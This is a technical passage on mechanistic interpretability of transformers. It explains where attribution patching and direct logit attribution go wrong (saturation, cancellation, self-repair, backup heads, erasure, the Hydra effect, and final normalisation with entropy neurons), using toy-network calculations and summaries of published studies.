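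In the invented network with its original threshold, T's score rises by 1 for each unit that A adds to the first entry of the stream and, through B, by 3 for each unit it adds to the second. The gradient is therefore $(1,3,0)$. Its dot product with A's output gives an estimated drop of 5 when A is removed, but the actual drop is 3.5. The estimate is too large because B's output stops falling once it reaches zero. With the threshold at 1.5, B's output and slope are both zero, so the gradient is $(1,0,0)$.

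| B's threshold | Replacement for A's output | Estimated change in T | Actual change in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | −5 | −3.5 |
| 1.5 | (2, 2, 0) | 0 | +1.5 |

An overestimate like the one in the first row does little harm, because researchers normally patch the highest-ranked components exactly and would discover the error. If the estimate misses a component, as in the second row, they don't patch it and the error goes unnoticed. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on missed components and identified two common causes of these misses.

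One reason attribution patching can be wrong is saturation, especially in attention. Suppose a head attends to one of two positions with a score difference of 8, and using the other prompt's query would reduce the difference to 0. The attention weight would fall from 0.9997 to 0.5, but attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.003 because the slope at 8 is so small. Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes. On a prompt that asks for a city's country, it found most of the attention components that attribution patching had missed in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

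The other source of error is near-cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, so the total is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, giving −9.975, the estimated total is 0.025, which is 20 times too small. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If the negative effect all passes through one layer, the estimate from the pass that blocks that layer is 10.

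They checked this explanation on the three most important neurons that the repeated passes recovered in one test. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Cancellation would produce such high ratios. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between different indirect routes.

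On Pythia models, the method with both corrections, called AtP\*, took less compute to find the most important components than any alternative tested. The tests covered only a few sets of prompts, often a single pair, and only small units such as neurons, queries and keys. A slope may predict the effect of replacing a whole layer's output less well, because that is a larger change.

### How far the slope can be trusted

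Later results on whole layers support that concern. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between the two was 0.006. Their own method reached 0.956 with a similar amount of computation.

Their method holds attention weights and normalisation scales fixed, as an attribution graph does, but replaces the slope of each neuron's activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. In GPT-2 that function is GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. GELU reaches its lowest point at an input of about −0.75, where its slope is zero. Its output there is −0.17, so the ratio is 0.23. If the input then rises to zero, the output rises by 0.17. Multiplying the change in input by the ratio gives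 this rise exactly, while multiplying it by the slope gives zero.

A fixed linear approximation can predict interventions better than the local gradient. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and for the residual stream as a whole. This does not mean that attention can safely be frozen, because the name task also depends on the inhibition heads, which work by changing where later heads attend.

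Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the network outside the patched component. They measured how sharply the model's output curves as a neuron's activation changes, and compared this with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

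They instead add the second-order term for the whole network. With $\delta = c' - c$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $Y$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat I + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

The size of the added term relative to $\hat I$ also flags components whose first estimate is unreliable. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 82%.

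The derivation requires a smooth function, but a ReLU consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner, so its second derivative is zero on either side. In the invented network with the threshold at 0.5, the warning score for A is therefore zero, even though the estimate is 5 and the true effect is 3.5. Zhang and Wang leave open how well their correction works on sparse autoencoder features, whose activation functions often have such corners.

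The reliability of attribution patching also varies between models, so it has to be checked on each one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated with exact patching effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, and the second value is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

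### Carrying the target backwards

Jantsch and colleagues' Layer-wise Target Propagation starts from the target token's unembedding vector and propagates it backward through the layers. At each point it gives a vector whose dot product with a component's output estimates that component's contribution to the token's score, both directly and through later components. Like an attribution graph, it includes indirect contributions, but it also follows the paths through queries, keys and gates. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, and no second prompt for comparison.

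Products can lead to double counting. If a gated neuron multiplies 3 by 2, its activation is 6. Holding the gate fixed credits all 6 to the other input, and holding the other input fixed credits all 6 to the gate, for a total of 12. Jantsch and colleagues weight the routes so that their weights add up to one, and do the same for the query, key and value of each head. By default, half the weight goes to the routes that carry content and half to those that control it, namely gates, queries and keys.

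On a set of factual prompts, the ranking of heads and neurons was best with about 80% of the weight on the control routes. This suggests that freezing gates and attention leaves out much of what distinguishes important components from unimportant ones.

Jantsch and colleagues compared the method with exact activation patching by scoring all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 examples of the name task.

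| Comparison with exact patching | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of scores, all heads | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation, all heads | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation, heads with a real effect | 0.905 |
| Overlap between the two lists of top 20 heads | 70% |

Jantsch and colleagues attribute the weak rank correlation to roughly 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order is mostly noise. That explanation is reasonable, and the estimate had the right sign for every head with a real effect. But only exact patching shows which heads have a real effect, and a researcher who relied on the method's top 20 would have missed six heads that belong there.

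A second test measured the probability of the right token as components were removed or restored in order of importance. The method did best on factual prompts. On the name task, ranking heads by the size of their activations scored slightly higher overall than the method did, 92.9 against 86.9.

The method also measures only the target's logit, so it misses components that help the target by suppressing its competitors. Suppose a new component in the original invented network writes $(0,0,-1)$. It lowers S's score from 1 to 0 and raises T's probability from 92% to 97%, but T's score stays at 3.5, so the method gives the component a contribution of zero. Jantsch and colleagues give the negative name mover heads as their example of suppression that the method misses. In GPT-2 Small, these are heads 10.7 and 11.10, and their outputs reduce the right name's lead over the other name.

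## Later components that cancel or replace an earlier one

The negative name movers lower the score of a name that earlier heads have just promoted. If a researcher removes those earlier heads, the negative name movers lower the score by less, which offsets part of the loss. Other heads may also begin to promote the name. With either change, the score drops by less than the removed heads' direct logit attribution, and sometimes it doesn't drop at all.

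### Two networks with the same total effect

Erasure happens in the normal run. If component B in the invented network writes along $(-4,0,0)$ instead of $(3,0,0)$, component A still writes $(2,1,0)$, so B's activation is still 0.5 and B adds $(-2,0,0)$. A's attribution for token T is 2 and B's is −2, so T scores 0. Without A, B is inactive and T still scores 0.

Now suppose that instead of B, the model has a backup component that writes $(2,0,0)$ only when the first entry of the stream is below 1. In the normal run that entry is 2, so the backup writes nothing and T gets its whole score of 2 from A. Without A the entry is 0, so the backup writes and T still scores 2.

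| Later component | Its attribution, normal run | T's score, normal run | Its attribution without A | T's score without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (erasure) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In both networks, A has a direct effect of 2, an indirect effect of −2 and a total effect of 0, so we can't tell the networks apart from these effects. We can tell them apart by removing only the later component, because removing B raises T's score from 0 to 2, while removing the backup changes nothing.

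The projection is misleading in the first network, because the 2 points that A writes towards T never reach the final score. The ablation result of zero summarizes A's role better. In the second network, the ablation result is the misleading one. A supplied all of T's score, as the projection indicates, and the zero shows only that the score would have been the same without A.

Researchers usually measure self-repair as the change in later components' contributions after an ablation. That change is +2 in both networks. Measured self-repair therefore includes cases where later components stop erasing the ablated component's output, as well as cases where backup components become active.

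### A head whose output later heads remove

Many components have to share the stream's limited dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues speculated that some of them manage memory by clearing directions the model no longer uses. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream.

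They tracked how much of each component's output remained in the stream at later layers. If $b$ is the output and $a$ is the stream at some later point, the projection ratio is

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing remains in its direction. In the erasure network above, A's ratio is 1 before B writes and 0.2 after, because B cancels the first entry of A's output and leaves the second.

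On 300 training samples, the ratio for head 2 in layer 0 stayed near 1 until the attention stage of layer 2, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that stage wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output.

Opposite outputs don't prove that the later heads respond to the early one, since all of them could be responding to something else in the text. Janiak and colleagues therefore subtracted the early head's output from the values that the layer-2 heads read, without changing the stream itself. The ratio after that attention stage was 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on what the early head had written.

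The cancellation also appears in the attributions. For the difference between the model's two highest-scoring tokens, the attribution of the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on the early head had a correlation of −0.702 with the early head's own attribution, and cancelled about 61% of it on average. An earlier forum version of *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* also compared the early head with the erasing heads' full output, and found a correlation of only −0.159. The erasing heads probably do other work too, which hides the pattern when comparing the attributions of whole heads.

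The early head's output happens to align with the unembedding vectors of a few tokens, including "bottom" and "State". Janiak and colleagues wrote prompts that these tokens naturally continue, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" and "I went to university at Michigan". Direct logit attribution assigned the head a clear contribution to the right answer. Feeding the head unrelated text hardly changed its attribution, but doing the same to other heads that scored highly on these prompts changed theirs greatly.

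Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head does not contribute directly to these predictions. The replacement test alone supports only the narrower claim that the head writes much the same vector whatever the text, and so cannot be working out that "bottom" is right. A constant push would still raise the score if it survived to the last layer. The projection ratios are the evidence that most of it does not. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over prompts with different right answers, which cancels a constant push, and checking the results with patching.

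### Heads that suppress a repeated word

The negative name movers erase more selectively. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, on ordinary web text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, and the head lowers that score, which makes "war" more likely.

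The head's weights fit this account. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

The head improves predictions on general text, because repeating a word is often a mistake there. On the name task it has a negative attribution, because the repeated word that earlier heads promote is the right answer. Someone who looked only at this task might conclude that the head harms the model.

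When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the two negative heads had less to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. The backup heads, which had not strongly suppressed the right name in the normal run, accounted for another part. Both kinds of head changed where they attended, because a name mover that copies a name makes the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less.

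A vocabulary projection would not show what suppresses the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues took the change in the name movers' output and passed on to later heads only the part perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding vector. Most backup heads responded almost as they did to the full change.

### Cancellation without a target

Some cancellation is much less specific. Patrawala and colleagues (2025) reported that the outputs of adjacent layers partly oppose each other in several model families, and suggested that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) tested this idea by removing a layer's output from the next MLP layer's input and measuring how the MLP's output changed.

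In ten models with gated neurons, the next MLP opposed the previous layer's output, but it opposed that layer's output at a different token at least as strongly. This shrank directions in the residual stream by 15% to 46% on average, although the MLP amplified a fifth to a third of them.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace the effect to the gates. The common gate functions dip slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a closed gate still lets a small negative amount through. If a gate's input is −1, SiLU gives about −0.27, so a neuron that reads 2 along its other read direction has an activation of −0.54. Most neurons in the layers they studied write roughly along the direction they read, so a closed gate makes them subtract a little of it. When they trained a small Qwen model further while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function, the cancellation between adjacent layers disappeared,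 but it remained when they did the same training without that change.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did not show this effect. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, much of the first half of the layers tends to erase what is already in the residual stream.

A later component can write less along a direction because an earlier one wrote there, and still treat that output no differently from any other. A test like the one on GELU-4L can therefore establish erasure by showing that the removal depends on the earlier output, but it doesn't establish that the model is clearing memory or rejecting a particular feature. The GELU-4L case is stronger than average because attention heads removed nearly all of one head's output.

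### Whole layers and the Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared projection with ablation for every attention and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with Chinchilla's design, a tenth the size of the one Lieberum and colleagues studied. It used 1,209 factual prompts, each made of a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner" and "professionally plays the sport of". Projection gave each layer's direct logit attribution for the model's top token, and ablation gave the layer's total effect on that token's score, measured by patching in the layer's output from each of 15 other prompts.

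In most layers and on most prompts, a layer's attribution was larger than the effect of ablating it, and the two measurements correlated well only in the late layers. The researchers had expected ablation to have the larger effect, because removing a layer also deprives later components of its output.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and projected every later layer's output again. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's score, lowered it less after the ablation. Attention layer 20 thus resembles the backup in the invented network, and the MLP layers resemble B.

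Across all the prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score at intermediate layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect to restore, and the last layers had few components after them that could respond. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLP layers that erased less than they did in the normal run.

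The experiment also shows that self-repair does not require dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, because the model was trained without it. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout.

### How far repair extends, and its sources

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts cover a narrow range of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models on general text. They define

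$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 points and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so removing a head that had been promoting the right token raised that token's score. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head.

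The final normalisation can cause self-repair without any later head or neuron. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges every other contribution. If the old divisor is 2% larger than the new one, a 10-point lead over another token grows by 0.2 points. Heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M isolate this effect because no MLP layer receives their output. Replacing one such head's output with zero sometimes raised the right token's score, which only the normalisation could have caused.

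Across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure depends heavily on how it was calculated. On many tokens, normalisation's contribution was larger than the direct effect, so Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They point out that the result could instead mean normalisation outweighed the direct effect in 30% of cases. They also describe the figure in places as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

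A second source of this compensation is a small number of neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that responded most to removing one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that responded most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less once the head was removed. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

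Rushing and Nanda caution that an ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce, so some self-repair may be an accident of the intervention. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses part of this concern in a hybrid image model. Its controls disturbed the model by the same amount as an ablation, but in ways unrelated to what the removed block computed. The size of the disturbance did not explain the compensation, which depended on the block's content.

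Self-repair might also arise because successive layers improve a running guess, a possibility Rushing and Nanda discuss. Several heads could then do the same job, and the first to do it would leave a signal that the job is done. One head in GPT-2 Medium fits this idea, since it contributed less when they added its own output to its input. Their informal observation that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups counts against it. Training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 Small grew steadily during fine-tuning on the name task until it shifted abruptly.

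### Whether backups switch on

An ablation cannot confirm that a backup component stays idle until another one fails, as the word "backup" suggests, because it compares only two states. Suppose a proportional version of the backup in the invented network reads the first entry of the stream, $x$, and writes $(2-x,0,0)$. Like the threshold version, it writes nothing in the normal run and adds 2 points when A is removed. Halving A's output, to $(1,0.5,0)$, distinguishes the two versions. The threshold version still writes nothing, so T scores 1, while the proportional version adds 1, so T scores 2.

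Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) ran a test of this kind on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B while the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation to the one for the opposite verdict. At each step they measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly neurons and parts of attention heads, contributed to the verdict.

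A unit that switched on would contribute the same amount over several steps and then jump. The contributions instead lay close to straight lines:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite verdict's activation. The constant "own" is what the unit contributes regardless of the verdict neurons, and $\gamma$ is the strength of its response to them. $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of those 68, so those 52 units worked against the verdict neurons' signal. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at two intermediate steps fairly well.

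Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is opposition that was already present and becomes visible when its target disappears. They extend this to GPT-2 Small's name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed such a line, each with a negative slope. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure would suggest, although the two studies measured different things.

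This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the units they tested. But they chose units whose write directions scored highly for words about truth and falsity, and they studied mainly one task. A negative slope also does not imply a negative attribution in the normal run. For example, a unit with own = 1 and $\gamma=-1$ responds to the verdict neurons even in the normal run, but it contributes 0 there and 1 at the midpoint, like the proportional backup.

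These results also help explain why ablation measurements are so noisy. Replacing an activation with zero or an average moves it to a different value of $\lambda$ on each prompt, so the same unit shows a different amount of repair each time. The weights partly predict which units will respond. The size of $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the alignment between a verdict neuron's write direction and the later unit's read directions, but this alignment did not predict whether the unit would oppose the signal or pass it on.

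### Accounting for the gap

When projection and ablation disagree, researchers can divide the gap among its sources. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, do this for heads that retrieve the right name in the name task:

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the removed heads' direct contribution to the right name's lead, and $H$ is the drop in that lead after ablation. $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other components' contributions, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. The erasure network above has $D=2$ and $R=2$, and the backup network has $D=2$ and $B=2$, so $H$ is zero in both.

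In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 points of self-repair. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression, 0.51 from other components, and nearly all the rest from normalisation. The term for other components, $B$, includes any erasing component outside the chosen suppression heads, so it doesn't measure backups alone.

Gupta and colleagues then removed similar amounts of direct contribution from six Pythia models. In further runs they held the main backup heads, and then the suppression heads as well, at their normal outputs so that they could not respond. The smallest and largest models gave these averages, in points of the right name's lead:

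| Measurement | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Drop in the lead | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Drop with backup heads held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Drop with backup and suppression heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

In the smaller model, removing the retrieval heads increases the lead, so ablation alone suggests that they are useless or slightly harmful. When the other heads cannot respond, removing the retrieval heads lowers the lead by 0.73, close to the 0.80 that the projection attributed to them. In the larger model, most of the damage from ablation reaches the output. Holding the responding heads fixed there gives a drop larger than the retrieval heads' direct contribution, so removing them must also have made some other components less helpful.

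The difference comes partly from how much suppression each model applies in the normal run. Suppression lowers the right name's lead by about 1.1 points in the smallest model, a quarter of the final lead, and by only 0.2 points in the largest. Similarly, the logit lens shows the lead in the four smaller models rising above its final value in the middle layers and then falling, while in the two largest it is highest at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and then correct themselves, but they have not tested this by intervention, and their prompts cover only the name task.

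Rushing and Nanda think it is unclear what the "true effect" of a fully repaired component would be. McGrath and colleagues suggest that philosophical work on actual causation, which deals with causes that had a backup, might help settle which component gets the credit. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair does limited harm to circuit finding, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate leaves them near the top of the ranking. That argument would apply to the retrieval heads in Pythia-12B, which keep about two thirds of their measured effect, but not to those in Pythia-410M, where a search by ablation would discard the heads that supply the answer.

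## Normalisation and directions the unembedding barely reads

Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalisation can offset the loss of an attention head by enlarging what the other components wrote. Direct logit attribution omits this effect because it holds the normalisation scale at its value from the original run. A component can therefore change a token's score without writing anything along that token's read direction.

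### What folds into the weights

The folding step used for the unembedding works for any matrix $W$ that reads a normalised vector, such as an MLP layer's read directions. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with the entries of the learned scale $\gamma$, and $C$ the matrix that subtracts a vector's average from each of its entries. For a stream vector $h$ with $d$ entries,

$$W\,\text{LayerNorm}(h) = \frac{(WDC)\,h}{\sigma} + W\beta, \qquad W\,\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{(WD)\,h}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

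Only the division by $\sigma$ or $r$ remains. No fixed matrix can absorb it, because doubling $h$ doubles the output of any matrix but leaves the normalised vector unchanged.

### What a fixed scale ignores

The divisor depends on every component's output. Suppose a researcher removes output $c$ from the final state $h$, and the scale changes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. With $\tilde u_t$ as the folded read direction of token $t$, the token's score drops by

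$$\frac{\tilde u_t\cdot h}{\sigma} - \frac{\tilde u_t\cdot (h-c)}{\sigma'} = \frac{\tilde u_t\cdot c}{\sigma} - \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\right)\frac{\tilde u_t\cdot(h-c)}{\sigma}.$$

The first term on the right is the component's direct logit attribution. The attribution ignores the second term, which is how much the new scale enlarges or shrinks the other components' contributions to the token's logit.

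Removing $c$ can raise or lower the scale, depending on how $c$ lies relative to the rest of the stream. It changes the squared length of the stream from $\lVert h\rVert^2$ to $\lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot c + \lVert c\rVert^2$. If $h\cdot c$ is negative, removing $c$ lengthens the stream and so shrinks all the other contributions.

The invented network shows this if we set component B's threshold to 1.5, which keeps B off, and add a final RMSNorm with every entry of $\gamma$ equal to one. The final state is $(2,1,1)$, so the scale is $\sqrt{6/3} = 1.41$. Without component A, the state is $(0,0,1)$ and the scale is $\sqrt{1/3} = 0.58$.

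| | T's score | S's score |
|---|---|---|
| With A | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Without A, scale held at 1.41 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Without A, scale recomputed | 0 | 1.73 |

A writes $(2,1,0)$, which has nothing along S's read direction, so its attribution for S is 0. Yet removing A raises S's score from 0.71 to 1.73, because the normalisation then divides the embedding's contribution by a smaller number. T's lead over S falls by 2.44 points, while attribution gives 1.41.

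In a large model, one component changes the scale far less, but the change applies to a token's whole score. Suppose a head contributes 0.2 points to a token that scores 15 and nothing to a rival that scores 13, and removing the head lowers the scale by 1%. The first token's score drops by 0.05, so attribution overstates the head's effect on that score by a factor of four. The rival's score rises by 0.13. The first token's lead therefore shrinks by 0.18, which is close to the attributed 0.2 because the lower scale raises both scores.

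### Measuring the error in GPT-2

One way to study the effect of normalisation is to compare a model with a version that lacks it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made such a version of GPT-2 Small by replacing each token's scale with a constant, the average scale over a few prompts. The scale varies little between tokens, apart from the first token and end-of-text markers, but replacing it everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair. Heimersheim therefore removed the normalisation steps gradually, fine-tuning the model between removals on about 500 million tokens in total.

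The resulting model was slightly worse than a GPT-2 Small trained further in the same way with normalisation in place. On The Pile, a large collection of text, its loss (the average negative log-probability given to the correct next token) was 2.90 instead of 2.85. Heimersheim estimates that using a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million would raise the loss by the same 0.05.

Heimersheim concludes that treating the scale as fixed probably hides no important behaviour. But a model that learns to do without normalisation may have used it before, and GPT-2's failure when all the scales were fixed at once suggests that it did. Direct logit attribution also differs from this procedure because it uses the scale from the actual run instead of an average, so its terms still add up to the real score. The error appears only when a researcher uses a term to predict what would happen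 without the component.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed normalisation first from the inputs of the MLP layers, then from the inputs of the queries and keys, then from those of the values, and finally before the unembedding. An extra training penalty kept the scale similar across token positions. They compared the losses with those of the original models and of copies given the same amount of ordinary further training.

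| GPT-2 model | Original | Further training, normalisation kept | Further training, normalisation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The gap between the last column and the original ranges from 0.03 to 0.10, so the correct token's typical probability is about 2% to 9% lower. Longer training did not close the gap to the models that kept normalisation. These figures come from a version of The Pile filtered to remove texts with characters missing from the training data. On the unfiltered text, the largest model without normalisation had an average loss of 130, because it gave almost no probability to some tokens in three of the 10,000 sequences.

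To measure the error in attribution, Baroni and colleagues define a component's direct effect by deleting its output from the final stream and letting the last normalisation respond. For token $t$, with unembedding vector $u_t$,

$$\text{DE}_t(c) = u_t\cdot\text{LN}(h_L) - u_t\cdot\text{LN}(h_L-c).$$

They calculated this and the direct logit attribution for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the score of the correct next token. They then divided the average absolute difference between the two by the average absolute direct effect.

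| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Further training, normalisation kept | 58% | 39–75% |
| Further training, normalisation removed | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero follows from the definitions, because the two quantities are identical when the scale is constant. The intervals for the other two versions overlap widely, so they give little evidence that ordinary further training increases the error. But even at the lower end of its interval, the error in the original model is almost a third of the average effect.

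Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was not consistently more or less accurate in models without normalisation than in models with it. They tested this by patching the residual stream before each layer on 480 prompts from the name task. They had reason to expect that removing normalisation would help, because a normalised vector doesn't respond to small changes along the stream's own direction, so a gradient can miss them. The result suggests that most of the error in this test comes from other nonlinearities.

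The 49% figure applies to the score of one token. Researchers often use attribution for the difference between two tokens' scores, and in the example with scores of 15 and 13, the error nearly disappeared from that difference. Baroni and colleagues do not report the error for such differences.

The figure also depends on deleting each head's whole output, including any part that is the same on every input. Deleting the output can change the length of the stream much more than replacing it with an average would. In the invented network, replacing A's output with the average used earlier, $(1,1,0)$, changes the scale from 1.41 to 1 and raises S's score by 0.29, whereas deletion raises it by 1.02. Baroni and colleagues used average replacements for individual neurons, but did not repeat the comparison between attribution and direct effect using those replacements. The error could be much smaller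 with a milder replacement.

### Neurons that act through the scale

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a milder replacement on neurons in the last MLP layer. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, first with the normalisation free to respond and then with its scale held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two measurements did not differ significantly. A fixed scale therefore seems adequate for most single neurons in that layer, although setting one neuron to its average is a much smaller change than removing a whole head.

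For another six neurons the difference was large, and in some cases holding the scale fixed removed most of the effect. Stolfo and colleagues had picked out these neurons, called entropy neurons, because their write directions are unusually long and projecting them onto the vocabulary gives nearly the same score to every token. Training normally includes a penalty that shrinks large weights, so a long write direction is unlikely to survive unless it is useful, even though the projection suggests that these neurons do almost nothing.

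The singular value decomposition of GPT-2 Small's unembedding gives 768 directions. Roughly the last dozen have singular values close to zero, so the unembedding barely reads them. The entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. Their output barely affects any logit directly, but it makes the residual stream vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks all the other contributions.

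Component B can do the same in the invented network. With its threshold back at 0.5, its activation is 0.5. If it writes along $(0,6,0)$ instead of $(3,0,0)$, it adds $(0,3,0)$, which is perpendicular to the read directions of both tokens.

| | Final state | Scale | T's score | S's score | T's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without B | (2, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 67% |
| With B | (2, 4, 1) | 2.65 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 59% |

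B's attribution is zero for both tokens, but B makes the prediction less confident. It divides both scores by the same number, so it can't change which token scores higher.

Entropy neurons also occur in larger models, but the share of their effect explained by the normalisation scale varies. It was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma models. Training with dropout may be one reason. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in dropout, and the unembedding's weakest directions were even weaker in the version trained with it. They did not test whether this leads to more entropy neurons.

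The strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 in the last layer, seems to work as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active on repeated text, where GPT-2 Small tends to be most certain of the next token. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the repeat, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence. The entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely probability is spread over tokens, fell by up to 70%. On naturally repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%.

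An earlier attention head helps drive this neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues made one induction head in layer 5 attend only to the first token, which effectively switches it off, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. The head therefore affects the model's confidence through a neuron whose own logit attribution is close to zero. Other heads and MLP layers probably pass the signal on, because for most entropy neurons the induction heads' outputs projected only weakly or negatively onto the neuron's read direction.

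Baroni and colleagues found the same neurons, which they call confidence neurons, in the models without normalisation. These neurons still had long write directions in the part of the stream that the unembedding barely reads. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the three strongest with their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalisation, the same replacement changed neither. Further training that kept normalisation weakened these neurons but did not disable them, so the complete loss of their effect must come from removing normalisation. This is also evidence against Heimersheim's view that a fixed scale hides nothing important.

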